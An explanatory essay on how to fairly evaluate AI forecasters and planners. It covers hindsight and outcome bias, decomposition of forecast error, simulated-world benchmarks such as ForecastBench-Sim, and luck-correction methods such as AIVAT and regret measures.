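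Some forecasters did expect faster progress. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, forecasters with good records on AI capabilities succeeded largely by taking straight-line trends on logarithmic graphs seriously. This suggests that evidence for faster progress was available, although some forecasters would have looked wise whatever happened, including the sceptics if progress had slowed in 2025.

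### The Millennium Prize forecast

Alexander's main example is a forecast from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven mathematical problems, and six were still open at the time of the forecast.

An AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems within months. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof shows that a flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result had passed a formal check in Lean, a language in which a computer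 verifies each step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, solved a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November.

OpenAI's researchers were surprised too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model had been in training only since late August. OpenAI set it to work on all six problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

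Whether an event was foreseeable depends heavily on when the forecast was made. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with AI tools for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had fallen, launched its own attempt, and had a proof by 5 September. A forecaster in June could not have known about the events of August and September, but someone who still gave 5% after hearing the rumours would have been ignoring evidence.

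Even the June forecasters could have extrapolated from AI's rapid gains on increasingly hard mathematics, so the event was not entirely unforeseeable. But one outcome can't show how far off 5% was, and anyone who chooses a higher figure now does so knowing what happened.

Earlier forecasts were also low. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. All these forecasts missed the same event, so together they count as one surprise.

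Whether the forecast missed depends on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported on 3 December that nobody had collected the prize money, and OpenAI has said it will not seek it. The 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.9025 on a question about a solution in 2026, but would get 0.0025 on a question about a prize awarded in 2026 if nobody wins one by the end of the year.

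### Rerunning the forecast with the shock's true value

Many forecasts combine a model with assumptions about the outside world. If an assumption turns out wrong, an evaluator can put the true value into the same model and see how much of the error disappears. Write g for the model, a for the assumed value, a* for the true value and y for the outcome. The error then splits into two parts:

y − g(a) = [g(a*) − g(a)] + [y − g(a*)].

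The first bracket is the error from the wrong assumption, and the second is the error from the model.

Suppose a forecaster models a port's freight as growing 1.5 times as fast as trade. The forecaster assumes trade will grow by 4%, and so predicts that freight will grow by 6%. A sudden tariff then shrinks trade by 2%, and freight falls by 4%. Given the true trade figure, the model would have predicted a 3% fall. Nine points of the ten-point error therefore came from the assumption about trade, and one came from the model.

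Central banks use this method to explain errors in their inflation forecasts. In December 2021, staff of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks projected inflation of 4.1% for the first quarter of 2022. Actual inflation was 6.1%. In a 2022 article in its *Economic Bulletin*, the ECB attributed about three-quarters of its staff's recent errors to wrong assumptions, mainly about energy prices. If that share applied to this quarter, the model would have given about 5.6% with the right assumptions, leaving half a percentage point unexplained.

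Whether a wrong assumption is excusable depends on how the forecaster chose it. The ECB takes its oil price assumptions from futures markets, so its staff can reasonably say that traders also failed to predict the rise. A forecaster who had guessed the oil price would have a weaker defence. A forecast can also be accurate by chance, because the error from a bad assumption offset the error from a bad model.

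Climate scientists face the same problem over decades. A climate model calculates how much the Earth warms for a given amount of greenhouse gas, but someone else has to guess how much gas people will emit. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that later occurred.

Without rerunning the old models, the researchers divided each projection's warming by its change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, and compared this ratio with the observed one. The ratios matched for 14 of the 17 projections. The four additional matches came from projections that had the physics about right but the forcing wrong.

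This is a fair way to judge the physics, but someone who used a projection to plan sea defences needed the right temperature, and for that purpose wrong emissions assumptions count as a real error. The same distinction separates the port's 96% without an earthquake from its 91.2% overall.

### Why rerunning a language model is harder

Unlike an inflation model, which uses only the numbers that economists give it, a language model may have been trained on text that reports the outcome. If an evaluator tells it about an earthquake in March and asks it to forecast the port's year again, a model trained the following January may reproduce the actual result instead of forecasting it. A web search can also reveal the result.

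The choice of facts can also reveal the outcome. Suppose an evaluator reruns the Millennium Prize forecast and adds that OpenAI had 10,000 agents working on the problems in September. The model may infer that the agents succeeded, because the evaluator probably wouldn't mention them otherwise. The improved forecast would then be little evidence of how good the model's judgement was in June.

One check is to run the model again with a false version of the shock, such as an earthquake that never happened. If it still predicts the real outcome, it has probably memorized that outcome. The evaluator also has to average several runs, because a language model's answers vary. In one set of hard questions described below, an agent's forecasts typically had a standard deviation of eight percentage points between runs. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation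 of 11 points, even if the new fact made no difference. Averaging eight runs of each version reduces that to four points.

Asking for conditional forecasts before the event, as in the paired questions about ports, is safer because the outcome doesn't exist yet and so can't leak. This works only for shocks that somebody thought to ask about. Simulated worlds, where an evaluator can reveal one fact at a time, avoid the problem.

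### An audit of forecasting agents

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026) tried to find out why AI forecasters fail. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, they gave AI agents 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of December. The agents were models whose training data ended before October, and they could search only about 15 million documents saved when the questions were written. Claude Opus 4.7, which had training data up to January 2026, appeared to know things from after that date. In an earlier version of the study, Liptay and colleagues concluded that they could not evaluate it on these questions.

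They then took 200 questions that another model had found difficult and had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 forecast each one eight times. On 89 questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. On 36, all eight were on the right side, and on the other 75 the results were mixed.

Liptay and colleagues say they cannot tell apart three possible explanations for consistent failures: the documents lacked a crucial fact, the question was too hard for the agent, or the outcome was a real surprise. Even when 20% is an excellent forecast, the event will still happen one time in five. Running the agent eight times reduces the randomness in its answers, but every run uses the same documents and is scored against the same outcome.

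The researchers chose these questions partly because earlier forecasts had scored badly on them, so bad luck is more likely among them. As with the ports that did not beat last year's figures, even a perfect forecaster looks wrong on questions chosen this way.

Expert human forecasters read the agent's work on 130 questions to look for mistakes in reasoning. Half were the agent's worst-scoring questions, roughly the bottom 5%. The other half were those where it did worst relative to a stronger system that FutureSearch had built, which had an average Brier score of 0.119 against the agent's 0.130. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning on only 24 questions, and judged most of the forecasts to be high quality despite their poor scores.

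One of the 24 concerned a Brazilian recycling bill that had stalled all year. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of December. It passed on 29 October, shortly before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit. The agent had made 17 searches about the bill's progress but none about the summit. The stronger system identified COP30 as a powerful reason to pass the bill and gave it a 70% chance. Because the evidence was available, the bill's passage should not count as an unforeseeable event.

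The stronger system's explanations also focused more on how its forecasts could be wrong. An analysis ranked "pre-mortem" or "post-mortem" reasoning, in which a forecaster considers why a forecast might fail, among the three most prominent features in 38% of the system's explanations but under 10% of the agent's. Part of this difference may come from presentation, because the researchers gave the stronger system's explanations a set structure.

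### Hindsight bias

Once people know what happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the result did little to reduce this effect.

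An auditor who knows that the Brazilian bill passed will find the COP30 summit a more obvious clue than it was in mid-October. FutureSearch's comparison with a stronger system is a good safeguard against this hindsight, because that system identified the summit without knowing the outcome. The researchers also reran the agent and kept only the errors it made both times.

The choice of cases still depends partly on hindsight. The agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing, and the stronger system gave it 70%. If the bill had failed, the agent would have had the better score, and the researchers would not have chosen the case for that gap. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the audit also left out forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons. An evaluator could avoid both problems by choosing the questions on which two systems disagreed most, regardless of the outcome, and hiding the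 outcomes from the auditors. Showing the outcomes to half of the auditors would reveal how much hindsight changes their verdicts.

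## What can be learned by running a simulated future many times?

Liptay and colleagues could not tell whether an agent that gave 20% to an event had made a mistake or been unlucky, because history happens only once. In a simulated world, an evaluator can rerun events from the moment of the forecast. If an earthquake strikes in 50 of 1,000 reruns, its probability was about 5%, and the evaluator can compare the forecast with that figure instead of with a single outcome.

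### How ForecastBench-Sim works

Lee and colleagues published the first version of ForecastBench-Sim in June 2026. It used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The computer played every side up to turn 60, and a program wrote a report on the state of the game. AI models used the report to forecast later events, and then the game continued. Nobody had to wait months for the answers, which could not have been in any model's training data. But each question had only one outcome, so luck affected the scores as much as in a real tournament.

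The November version removes most of that luck. Lee and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Run a simulated world to a chosen moment and save its complete state.
2. Write a report on the current state, the history of the main quantities and the events so far. The model sees only this.
3. Ask the model for probabilities of later events.
4. Restore the saved state 1,000 times and run it forward, each time with a new random seed, the number that fixes all the simulator's chance events.
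5. Count the share of replays in which each event occurs. This share, q, estimates the event's probability.

The study used three simulators.

| | Micropolis (a city) | FreeCiv (a strategy game) | Starsim (an epidemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 15 cities, each paused twice | 8 games | 4 regions |
| Paused at | Game years 20 and 30 | Turn 60 | Day 20 |
| Forecasts for | 3 to 10 game years later | Turns 90 to 210 | Days 40 and 60 |
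| Main use | Rare events | Revising after new facts | Effects of vaccination |

Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, generally at the lowest reasoning setting each allowed, so the results may understate what the models can do. They compared the scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many public benchmarks into one number.

### Removing the luck of the outcome

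By the algebra that proved the Brier score proper, a model that reports f has an average Brier score over all the replays of

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The evaluator now has a good estimate of the true probability, q, and can subtract the savant's loss, q(1 − q). This leaves the excess score, (f − q)², because MacKay's luck term averages to zero across the replays.

If we could replay the port's year 1,000 times, the 91.2% forecast would score better than the 96% forecast whenever fewer than 93.6% of the replays ended in a yes. The chance of that is 99.6%. With one outcome per port, it took about 560 unrelated ports to reach a 98% chance that the 91.2% forecast would score better.

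Some error remains because 1,000 replays are a finite sample. The estimate of q has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/1,000), which is at most 1.6 percentage points. On average, this raises the measured excess score by q(1 − q)/1,000, or at most 0.00025, and by the same amount for every model. MacKay's forecaster who was ten percentage points off on a 50% question would have a measured excess of about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.003. When the forecast was scored on a single outcome, the standard deviation due to luck was 0.1.

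The error matters more for very rare events. If something never happens in 1,000 replays, its probability could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Conditional questions also have larger errors, because they use only the replays in which the condition held. Lee and colleagues required at least 100 such replays, so the standard error can be as high as five percentage points.

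Replaying the same worlds more times cannot make up for having few of them. A forecaster who happens to understand one port's trade will look skilled no matter how often we replay that port. The FreeCiv results come from only eight games, however many times each was replayed.

### Rare events in a simulated city

Micropolis is the open-source release of the computer game SimCity. In the study, cities developed without a mayor while the simulator produced earthquakes, tornadoes, floods, plane crashes and occasionally monsters. Each model answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions. For 940 of these questions, q was above zero but no higher than 5%.

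Because the Brier score barely separates forecasts of such rare events, Lee and colleagues used the excess log score, measured in bits:

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

For an event with a 1.5% chance, a forecast of 5% costs 0.025 bits and one of 30% costs 0.42.

All 24 models overestimated the probability of these rare events on average. Their mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the mean q was 1.5%. More capable models tended to overestimate less, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between the index and the mean forecast.

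Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose the chance of a tornado is 1% in half of the cities and 9% in the other half, and nothing in the report shows which cities are which. The best forecast is 5% everywhere. If the evaluator keeps only the questions with a q of 5% or less, only the 1% cities remain, and the best forecast looks five times too high. Choosing questions by probability instead of outcome avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but it still penalises forecasters for not knowing which questions the evaluator would keep.

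A fairer comparison is with the base rate, which Lee and colleagues calculated by averaging the probabilities of similar questions in the other worlds. It does not depend on which questions the evaluator keeps, but it uses results that the models never saw. In the table, lower scores are better.

| Questions | Best model | Base rate | Models that beat the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, q between 5% and 95% (excess Brier) | 0.043 | 0.071 | 17 of 24 |
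| Micropolis, rare events (excess bits) | 0.048 | 0.124 | 16 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, q between 5% and 95% (excess Brier) | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, rare events (excess bits) | 0.151 | 0.268 | 9 of 24 |

An excess Brier score of 0.043 means a typical error of about 21 percentage points, so even the best model's forecasts for Micropolis were often far off.

In FreeCiv, the base rate itself averaged 17% on rare events whose mean q was 2%, which shows how strong the selection effect can be. The models' forecasts there were also poor for other reasons. On questions with a q between 5% and 95%, their correlation with the true probabilities was only 0.19. In a small test with more reasoning, five of seven models improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

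A good score on rare events alone can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on FreeCiv's rare events but 22nd on its more uncertain questions, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked 18th on the rare events and first on the uncertain questions. Models that gave low probabilities to everything did well on rare events but badly on more common ones. An evaluator who wants to measure judgement about disasters needs to include more likely events and score them all together.

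### Revising a forecast after a revealed fact

Lee and colleagues also tested how models revise their forecasts. After a model answered a FreeCiv question, they told it one fact about turns 61 to 90, for example that a civilisation had gained at least four cities, and asked again. The right answer was now the event's frequency among the replays where that fact was true.

When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, models revised their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time, but the sizes of the revisions were much less accurate. Averaged across the models, the forecast for a question moved by 17 percentage points, while the true probability moved by 7. As a result, the average excess score worsened slightly, by 0.002.

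The models' scores worsened when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, for example when they were told that a civilisation had lost three cities and asked how many it would have later. Scores on these questions worsened by an average of 0.053, while scores on the other questions improved slightly, by 0.006.

A model can improve in this way without understanding the fact. If an irrelevant fact leaves the true probability at 50%, a model that moves its forecast from 30% to 40% still improves its excess score from 0.04 to 0.01, because it has partly corrected an earlier error. On average, the models' scores improved slightly with facts about civilisations that the question did not mention.

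Most of the error existed before the fact was revealed. A forecaster who knew the original probability but ignored the new fact would have had an excess score of 0.015, compared with 0.089 for the best model.

### Forecasting an epidemic with and without a vaccine

A simulator can also settle causal questions, which evaluators can rarely score in the real world. In the June version, Lee and colleagues changed saved FreeCiv games by giving a civilisation a new form of government or 500 extra gold. All nine models they compared made better forecasts of the altered games when told about the change, though the researchers still simulated only one future for each altered game.

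The November version uses Starsim, a simulator that follows the spread of disease between individuals. Each region had 5,000 people, and the report gave the rate of transmission and the infections up to day 20. Models then forecast new infections by days 40 and 60, first without a vaccine and then with one given on day 21 to 25%, 50% or 90% of people. The vaccine cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%.

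The replays show how much the vaccine's effect depended on timing. These are the median numbers of new infections between days 20 and 60:

| Region | No vaccine | 25% vaccinated | 50% vaccinated | 90% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least contagious disease | 2,824 | 1,383 | 494 | 55 |
| Most contagious disease | 866 | 656 | 450 | 139 |

In the second region, about 4,000 people had already caught the disease by day 20, so the vaccine came too late for most of them.

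Models gave five percentiles for each number. Lee and colleagues scored these with an approximation of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. They then subtracted the score of the replays' own percentiles.

More capable models forecast better under vaccination. Across the 23 models that answered everything, the rank correlation between accuracy and the capabilities index was 0.67 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.85). However, the correlation was 0.75 without the vaccine, so the more capable models may have understood the epidemic better, rather than the vaccine's effect on it. In the vaccinated region, 22 of the 23 models did worse when their no-vaccine forecasts were scored instead, which is better evidence that models used the information about the vaccine.

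### When growth suddenly breaks

More capable models do not always forecast better. Merrill, Lee and Karger, in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), asked 28 models to forecast quantities in FreeCiv such as a civilisation's treasury or territory. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but −0.42 at 210 turns, where the more capable models tended to do worse.

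The more capable models went wrong mainly in their 90th percentiles. They recognised rapid growth and raised the 90th percentile, but left the 10th about where weaker models put it. When war or some other shock ended the growth, the 90th percentile was far too high.

The problem shows up in the pinball loss, the part of the CRPS that scores a single percentile. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.1 for each unit the estimate is above the outcome and 0.9 for each unit it is below. For example, one model might put the 90th percentile of daily infections at 1,000 and another at 100,000.

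| Actual infections | Loss from 1,000 | Loss from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (growth breaks) | 80 | 9,980 |
| 50,000 (growth continues) | 44,100 | 5,000 |

The high estimate is much better if growth continues and much worse if it breaks.

To test this explanation, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics that grew rapidly until a public-health intervention slowed them. They gave models the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was 0.61. More capable models were therefore at a disadvantage only when the growth before the drop was accelerating.

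A comparison within the Llama 3.1 family suggests that larger size and training to follow instructions both seem to encourage models to extend a curve too far. On accelerating series that later broke, the version trained to follow instructions had at least ten times the error of the untuned version in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This never happened on straight-line series without a break.

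These tests harshly penalize any forecaster who allows for continued growth, because every artificial epidemic included an intervention. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the 2008 crisis and episodes of hyperinflation, but they chose all three because the growth had ended. They acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often models would fail in practice. Their best real-world evidence comes from measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962, where they used every season with adequate data. The correlation fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead.

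Telling the models what the data measured helped only sometimes. It turned the correlation positive for COVID-19 cases but made no difference for hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazil's prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

An evaluator using only yes-or-no questions would have missed this. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same FreeCiv percentiles into the probability of exceeding a typical value, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.50. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the CRPS keeps rising as a forecast gets further from the outcome.

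### Why the May and November results differ

The epidemic results are fairly easy to reconcile. In November, the report gave the population size and transmission rate, and the prompt announced the vaccine, so a capable model could work out when the disease would run out of people to infect. In May, the model was given a rising series with no explanation and no hint of an intervention.

The FreeCiv results are harder to explain. In November, more capable models did better on numerical questions at every horizon, with an overall correlation of 0.59. The May study had found a correlation of −0.36 at 150 turns, the longest of these horizons. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of questions. The May study included treasuries, which fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds. The November questions left them out and included several kinds of count that can only rise,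 such as the number of wonders built. The models and prompts also differed, and the May study scored each forecast against a single future.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether upper estimates are too high or too low. In November, the models' 75th percentiles for FreeCiv 150 turns ahead were clearly too low, since 56% of outcomes were above them when only 25% should have been. The same was true for measles at twenty weeks, where the figure was 82%.

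In the May study, only 21% of measles outcomes sixteen weeks ahead fell below the models' 90th percentiles. More capable models came closer to the correct 90%, but their occasional overshoots were enormous. Five models had an average error, measured by CRPS, above 100,000 cases at twenty weeks, while some of the most accurate averaged about 400 at long horizons. Whether the more capable models did worse therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts errors or adds up their sizes. Scoring the logarithm of the number of cases would be a reasonable compromise, because it would penalise a huge overshoot without letting it outweigh everything else.

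### How much of the error could a model have avoided?

The replays start from the simulator's full state, but the model receives only a report, so even a model that used the report perfectly would usually have an excess score above zero.

Suppose the port's simulator contains a hidden fault that is either safe or has a 10% chance of slipping, with equal probability. The true chance of a yes is then 96% or 86.4%, and the best forecast without knowing the fault's condition is 91.2%. That forecast has an excess score of 0.0023 in either case. A forecaster who always reports 96% scores zero at safe ports and 0.0092 at the others, or 0.0046 on average. In general,

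average excess = (f − r)² + variance of q,

where r is the average q among all the worlds that fit the report, and the variance is taken over those same worlds. The variance is the cost of unavoidable ignorance. It is the same for every forecaster, so it does not bias rankings over many worlds, but it makes all the models look worse than they are. With only a few worlds, it also brings back some luck, because a careless forecast may happen to suit the hidden state.

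Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply with a simple forecast that uses only numbers printed in the epidemic report. In the least contagious region, 327 people were infectious on day 20 and 4,569 had never been infected. Each person met about six others a day, with a 3% chance of transmission per contact, so the standard equations predict

6 × 0.03 × 327 × 4,569/5,000 ≈ 54

new infections a day at that point, while about 33 people recover. Repeating this calculation for each later day gave forecasts within 2% to 12% of the true median. Only seven of the 24 models did better, although this method gave a single number with no allowance for uncertainty.

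The reply is convincing for the epidemic, where most models clearly failed to use what they had been told. It is weaker for FreeCiv, whose November report contained no map. The models could read the reports, since in June they answered questions about the game's current state almost perfectly. But nobody has measured how much a perfect forecaster could have inferred about the game's future. The researchers suggest giving models the full state, or varying how much of it they see.

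### Simulated shocks and real ones

Micropolis can produce only the disasters that its programmers wrote, and most of them appear in the questions. A model can therefore do well if its forecasts match how often tornadoes strike in the game. This tests forecasts of unforeseeable events whose timing is unknown but whose frequency is known, not whether a forecaster allows for events nobody has imagined. The simulators' code is also public and probably in the models' training data. Lee and colleagues propose changing the worlds and hiding some of the rules, which would make the test harder to memorise, but someone would still have to write the new shocks.

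Model rankings from simulated worlds agree with some real-world benchmarks more than others. The November study's combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Much of the agreement may reflect general capability, because capable models tend to do well on every test. After adjusting for the capabilities index, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and all three 95% intervals included zero. There is little evidence so far that the simulations measure a forecasting skill separate from general capability.

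Lee and colleagues present the benchmark as a complement to real-world forecasting and suggest that its unlimited supply of questions could also help train AI forecasters. They have not yet tested whether training in simulated worlds improves real-world forecasts.

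## How should an AI system's plan be judged when events upset it?

The models in ForecastBench-Sim predict what will happen to a simulated city but cannot change it. An AI system that ran the city would have to decide where to build and whether to pay for flood defences, and an evaluator would have to judge its plan.

Plans are harder to score than forecasts. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in a few months, but a plan for running a port produces one result at the end of the year. The plan also changes what happens next, so two systems that start from the same position soon face different problems. And nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out, so if an earthquake ruins a well-run port's earnings, the evaluator can't know what another plan would have earned that year.

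### Outcome bias

People tend to rate a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when told that the man had died.

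Across the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The true bias may be larger, because each student saw both versions of a case and many said they remembered and repeated their first rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It appeared even among people who said that evaluators should ignore the outcome.

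The outcome of a rejected option can also affect how people rate a decision. When Baron and Hershey described gambles for money to people, they thought better of a choice if the rejected option had turned out badly.

Judging a plan by its outcome is reasonable when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result is then some evidence of a bad decision. This justification is weaker for AI systems, since an evaluator can save everything the system read before it acted.

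### Comparing a plan with the best one in hindsight

Suppose an earthquake has a 5% chance of striking the port each year and would cost it $40 million. Insurance costs $1.5 million a year. Without insurance the expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = $2 million, so insurance saves $0.5 million a year on average.

An evaluator might measure each plan's hindsight regret, which is how much more the plan cost than the best plan for the year that actually happened. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars.

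| | No earthquake | Earthquake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with insurance | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost without insurance | 0 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Regret with insurance | 1.5 | 0 | 1.425 |
| Regret without insurance | 0 | 38.5 | 1.925 |

In 19 years out of 20, the insured port seems to have wasted $1.5 million, while the uninsured port seems to have made no mistake. The ports have a 60% chance of going ten years without an earthquake, which would put the uninsured port $15 million ahead.

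Average regret still ranks the plans correctly over a very long record, because the evaluator subtracts the same benchmark from both. But an evaluator who counts how often each plan was best in hindsight will prefer the uninsured port, no matter how long the record is.

A fairer benchmark is the best plan anyone could have chosen with the information available at the time. Here that plan is to buy insurance, so the insured port has a regret of zero and the uninsured port has a regret of $0.5 million, whether or not an earthquake strikes. Regret measured this way corresponds to a forecast's excess score, and calculating it also requires the true probability.

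The evaluator must also say in advance what the plan is meant to achieve. If insurance cost $2.5 million, buying it would lose money on average, but it might still be the right choice for a port if a $40 million loss would bankrupt it.

### Reducing luck in the results

The simplest remedy is to run each system many times. As with forecast questions, averaging T independent results divides the variance by T.

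Suppose two AI systems each run a simulated port. Each system's annual profits have a standard deviation of $10 million, mostly because trade rises and falls, and one system earns $1 million a year more on average. If the systems are tested on separate random years, the difference between two results has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200. Each system then needs 800 simulated years for the true lead to be twice the standard error of the measured lead.

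Giving both systems the same random events helps a great deal, because

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If good and bad years affect both ports alike, so that their profits have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls from 200 to 20, and 80 years are enough.

Reusing a random seed may not give every system the same outside events. If the simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, a system that orders an extra crane may use up the number that would have decided the weather. The programmer should give each kind of event its own sequence. Events that the systems cause, such as a strike over low pay, should still differ.

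The evaluator can also subtract a control variate, a quantity that varies with the result and has a known average. With v for the result, w for the control variate, ω for its average and c for a constant, the corrected result is

v − c(w − ω).

The correction averages to zero, so it introduces no bias. The best choice of c is Cov(v, w)/Var(w), which multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between v and w.

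Suppose trade grows by 3% in an average year, and each extra percentage point adds $4 million to the port's profit. If trade grows by only 1% and the port earns $12 million, the adjusted profit is 12 − 4 × (1 − 3) = $20 million. If the correlation between trade growth and profit is 0.9, this adjustment removes 81% of the variance in profit. But if the system had increased trade by setting low prices, the adjustment would take away some of the credit the system deserved.

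### AIVAT, a correction for luck in poker

Poker is a good test of such methods because luck strongly affects the results and its probabilities are known exactly. A program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet), which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

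Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed a much more precise measure. It uses a value function, which estimates how many chips a player will win from any position. Whenever the dealer turns over a card, the evaluator adds this correction to the player's result:

average value over all the cards that could have come − value after the card that came.

Suppose a player has a 25% chance of getting a good card, which would make the position worth 20 chips, while any other card would make it worth −4. The position's average value before the card is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (−4) = 2 chips. If the player gets the good card and wins 25 chips, the corrected result is 25 + (2 − 20) = 7. If the player gets a bad card and loses 3 chips, the corrected result is −3 + (2 + 4) = 3.

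The corrections average to zero even if the value function is wrong. A poor value function removes less luck, but it favours no player, and players cannot improve their expected result by adapting their play to it.

An earlier method, MIVAT, corrected only for luck in the cards. Good players also have to make some choices at random, such as when to bluff, so AIVAT corrects for those too. It also averages over the other private cards the player might have held, weighting each possibility by how likely the player was to bet the same way with those cards. Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself.

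| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips |
|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 |
| MIVAT | 21.29 |
| MIVAT with averaging over private cards | 16.07 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation by just over 68%, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. In a much smaller poker game, where the value function was nearly perfect, the reduction was more than 99%. The reduction fell to between 48% and 75% against an opponent who called or raised at random, because the value function no longer fitted the play. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the technique worked even better for DeepStack, another poker program.

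AIVAT needs the exact probability of every chance event. To improve on MIVAT, it also needs the full strategy of at least one player, including how often that player would have made each choice. An evaluator can usually get the strategy from a poker program but not from a person.

The evaluator must also fix the value function before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed why using 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. Pluribus had lost chips overall, but an analysis using AIVAT had found that it was superhuman, a result Kim and Sandholm accept. By deliberately fitting value functions to the finished hands, they could "prove" that the same player had won or lost, as they chose. Another fitted function made all 14 players look like big winners, which is impossible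 in a game where one player's gain is another's loss.

The same correction works for the port if everyone agrees that an earthquake has a 5% chance. The uninsured port's expected loss is $2 million. After an earthquake, its corrected result is −40 + (−2 + 40) = −$2 million, and after a quiet year it is 0 + (−2 − 0) = −$2 million. The insured port's result is always −$1.5 million, so the evaluator ranks the plans correctly after one year.

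But if the evaluator wrongly puts the chance at 1%, the uninsured port's corrected result is −$0.4 million every year, which always looks better than the insured port's. A programmer can look up the probabilities in a simulator, but the evaluator of a real port has to estimate them, and the correction is only as accurate as that estimate.

### CivBench

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had AI models compete at the strategy game Civilization V. Each game had eight players, and the models chose the overall strategy while the game's built-in AI carried it out. The study covered 307 games with seven models, and each model was tested in two setups. It either read reports on the game directly or read a weaker model's summaries of them.

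A win or loss gives very little information about a game that lasts hundreds of turns. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model to estimate, on every turn, each player's chance of winning the game, and rated players mainly on those estimates. A player who leads for most of the game and then loses to a late surprise still gets credit for the lead. In 146 of 551 games, the eventual winner had not scored highest on this measure. They adjusted the scores in those games so that the winner still came first, but removing the adjustment left the overall ranking almost unchanged.

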